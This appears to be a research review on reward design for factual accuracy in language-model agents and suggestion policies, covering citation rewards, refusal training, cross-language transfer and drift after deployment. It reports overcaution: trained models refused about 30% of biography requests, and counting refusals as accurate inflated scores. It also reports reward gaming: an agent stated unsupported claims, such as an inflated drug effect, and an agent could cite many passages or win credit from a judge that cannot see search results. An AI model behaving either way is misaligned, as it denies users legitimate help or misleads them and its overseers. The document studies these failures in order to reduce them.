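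In *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026), rewarding correct answers raised the accuracy of an agent that answers medical questions from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims without a supporting citation rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. In the paper's example, an agent recommends the right heart drug but says it reduces events by 38%, when the trial found 14%.

They then gave credit for a correct answer only if every claim cited a retrieved passage that supported it. Unsupported claims fell to 4.7% and accuracy was 75.1%. This result is more convincing than the one for VERITAS because GPT-5.5 judged the claims, while a smaller model had supplied the reward. The reward also includes a small penalty for each search, because an agent could otherwise improve its chances of citing a supporting passage by collecting many and citing them all.

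The reward for a policy that searches before suggesting a question needs a similar condition. For example, "Which Xiaomi routers under 2,500 PHP support Wi-Fi 6?" should earn credit only if the search returned such a router. If the reward depends on clicks or on a judge that can't see the search results, the policy can earn credit for the question even when the search found nothing.

### Between short and long answers

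Wang and colleagues, at Peking University and Xiaomi, trained models on short and long questions together. The short questions were trivia and maths problems, and a quarter of the maths problems had no solution. A correct answer earned 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. The model had to answer some of the long questions from a web page of 32,000 to 80,000 characters. The others were open-ended versions of trivia questions. The model had to answer these from memory, but the checker could read the source documents.

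After training, the models refused more often. Qwen3-4B's refusals rose from 53.9% to 96.5% on one set of unanswerable questions and from 5.5% to 74.2% on unsolvable maths problems. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, its wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but its correct answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%.

Qwen3-4B also refused about 30% of requests for biographies, which call for long answers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training on short questions, but the reward for long answers may have directly encouraged refusals. In their tests, they count a refusal as fully accurate because it makes no false claims. If the training reward did the same, a refusal would have received 0.8, which is 1 minus a 0.2 penalty for thin content. Counting refusals as accurate also inflates the test results. The share of biographies counted as fully accurate rose from 5% to 44%, and refusals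 probably account for about 30 points of that.

The answers the models did give became shorter, as described earlier for Qwen3-4B. The other model, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, went from 14.2 claims per answer to 5.4 when it had a document to read.

The model's tendency to refuse unanswerable questions didn't carry over to differently worded instructions. In one experiment, half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers left that instruction out of the test prompts, the model refused none of the unanswerable questions.

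Wang and colleagues also tested rewarding the reasoning behind long answers. Checking every claim in the reasoning improved answers based on a document but worsened answers to open questions, possibly because the checker treated tentative or later corrected steps as false claims. Checking a short summary of the reasoning gave mixed results compared with checking only the answer. The step rewards above may have worked better because they were used to train models on questions with short answers, where most of the checkable claims are in the reasoning, whereas a long answer already states most of its claims openly.

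In their later work with checklists, Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on two tasks unlike the training questions. CL-bench scores responses against a checklist for each task, and the creative writing test compares each response with a fixed model's. The figures are percentages:

| Reward | Qwen3-4B: CL-bench | Creative writing | DeepSeek 8B: CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
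| None | 12.6 | 20.8 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Support only | 9.0 | 10.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Support, coverage, preference | 13.6 | 29.2 | 9.5 | 5.8 |
| Coverage only | 15.9 | 37.6 | 9.2 | 5.6 |

Rewarding support alone made both models worse at both tasks, while adding coverage and preference made them better. A strict factual reward can do less damage. The binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues left general helpfulness almost unchanged. Still, anyone who trains a general assistant with a factual reward should test the assistant on tasks where facts are not the main concern.

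### New subjects, languages and judges

Training on reading questions can improve a model's performance in other subjects. FaithRL raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school maths from 75.6% to 85.8%, compared with 79.2% for GRPO with the answer reward. The results on factual tests were weaker. HaluEval accuracy rose from 45.9% to 50.1%, which is no better than guessing and slightly below GRPO's 50.9%. On TruthfulQA, FaithRL reached 39.7%, while imitating a larger model reached 41.1%.

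Other work also suggests that transfer depends on the subject. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that gains in recalling facts carried over from one set of questions to another. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training on maths helped in every other subject tested, while training on the other subjects had little effect elsewhere or did harm. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that open conversation improved much less with rewards for checkable answers than with a reward model used on open-ended prompts. Suggesting questions is open-ended, so a developer should train on real conversations and not count on gains from factual questions carrying over.

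There is less evidence on whether the gains carry over to other languages. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) notes that most evaluations of hallucination are in English, and few published experiments test a factuality-trained model in a language absent from its training. Li and Ng come close to such a test. They trained three models on English questions, and all three improved on HalluQA, which is in Chinese. However, they don't report ordinary GRPO's score on HalluQA.

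The gains may not carry over to other languages. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, gave an English model further training on Persian text from which they had removed certain facts. Most of the facts the model had learned in English did not carry over to Persian. Hallucination detectors can also do worse in other languages. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) describes a detector that uses a model's internal activity. With one model, it scored 98.4 in English, 96.2 in French, 89.1 in Bangla and 78.5 in Amharic. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) found that detectors trained only on English did significantly worse in other languages, but that training on all five languages together largely solved the problem. A shop that expands to a new country should therefore test its judge on labelled suggestions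 in the local language.

Some gains hold up with judges not used in training. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for the reward and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check biographies and answers to open questions, and claims still became more accurate. That makes it less likely that the models had merely learned to score well with one judge, though a different judge can still make the same mistakes as the training judge.

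### What changes after deployment

A deployed policy keeps suggesting what earned rewards in training, even as the catalogue, the assistant's tools and the users change. The live tests of QueryAgent-R1 and ByteDance's system each lasted seven days, which is too short to show how quickly the gains fade. Much of what follows is therefore inferred from how the rewards work.

Fresh data is enough if the reward still describes a good suggestion. If it doesn't, more training will reinforce the wrong behaviour.

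| Change | Effect | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and stock | Suggestions assume offers that no longer exist | Current catalogue data, and a search before display |
| New kinds of product | A judge without evidence may reject real products as impossible | Product information for the judge |
| Tools added or removed | Suggestions no longer match what the assistant can do | A new rule for a judge, or new runs for an executed check |
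| New users or languages | Suggestions suit the previous users | New conversations, and new clicks if clicks supply the reward |
| A different goal, such as serving business buyers | The criteria reward the wrong suggestions | A new reward |

The catalogue changes fastest. If 1% of the true suggestions that mention a price became false each day, and none became true again, about 26% would be false after 30 days. The rule that a suggested product must exist stays the same, so the reward needs only current data. Between training runs, the search run before suggestions are displayed, described earlier, can catch outdated offers.

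Changes to tools affect the two kinds of answerability differently. Suppose Alibaba connects its shopping assistant to a weather service. The judge's instructions reject subjects outside shopping, so "Can you tell me if it will rain tomorrow?" would still receive no reward until someone rewrote that rule, even if the training conversations were recent. A check that runs the question through the assistant would need no new rule, because the assistant would now return a forecast, but the policy would still need training on the new results. If Alibaba later removed the service, it should filter out weather questions until it had retrained the policy.

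A developer could reduce this retraining by listing the assistant's tools in the policy's prompt and varying the list during training. The rain question would earn a reward only when the list included a weather service. To check whether the policy uses the list, the developer should test it with a tool that never appeared in training. The developer should also test changes to the rest of the prompt, because Wang and colleagues' model stopped refusing when one sentence was missing.

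New users affect a learned reward more than a written one. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) found that the error of trained reward models rose by 138% on average when they scored tasks they hadn't seen. Those tasks were for software agents, so the figure is only indirect evidence. ByteDance's click-trained model also became less accurate on suggestions from a new policy, and such a model needs new clicks before it can guide further training. Written criteria don't depend on past clicks, but a judge still needs current information on topics like delivery and returns, where QualEQS was already weak.

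Regular human reviews can show which kind of update is needed. If both the reviewers and the reward reject more suggestions than before, the reward still works and the policy needs retraining. If the reviewers reject suggestions that the reward accepts, the checker needs better information or a new rule, and the developer should fix that before retraining the policy.
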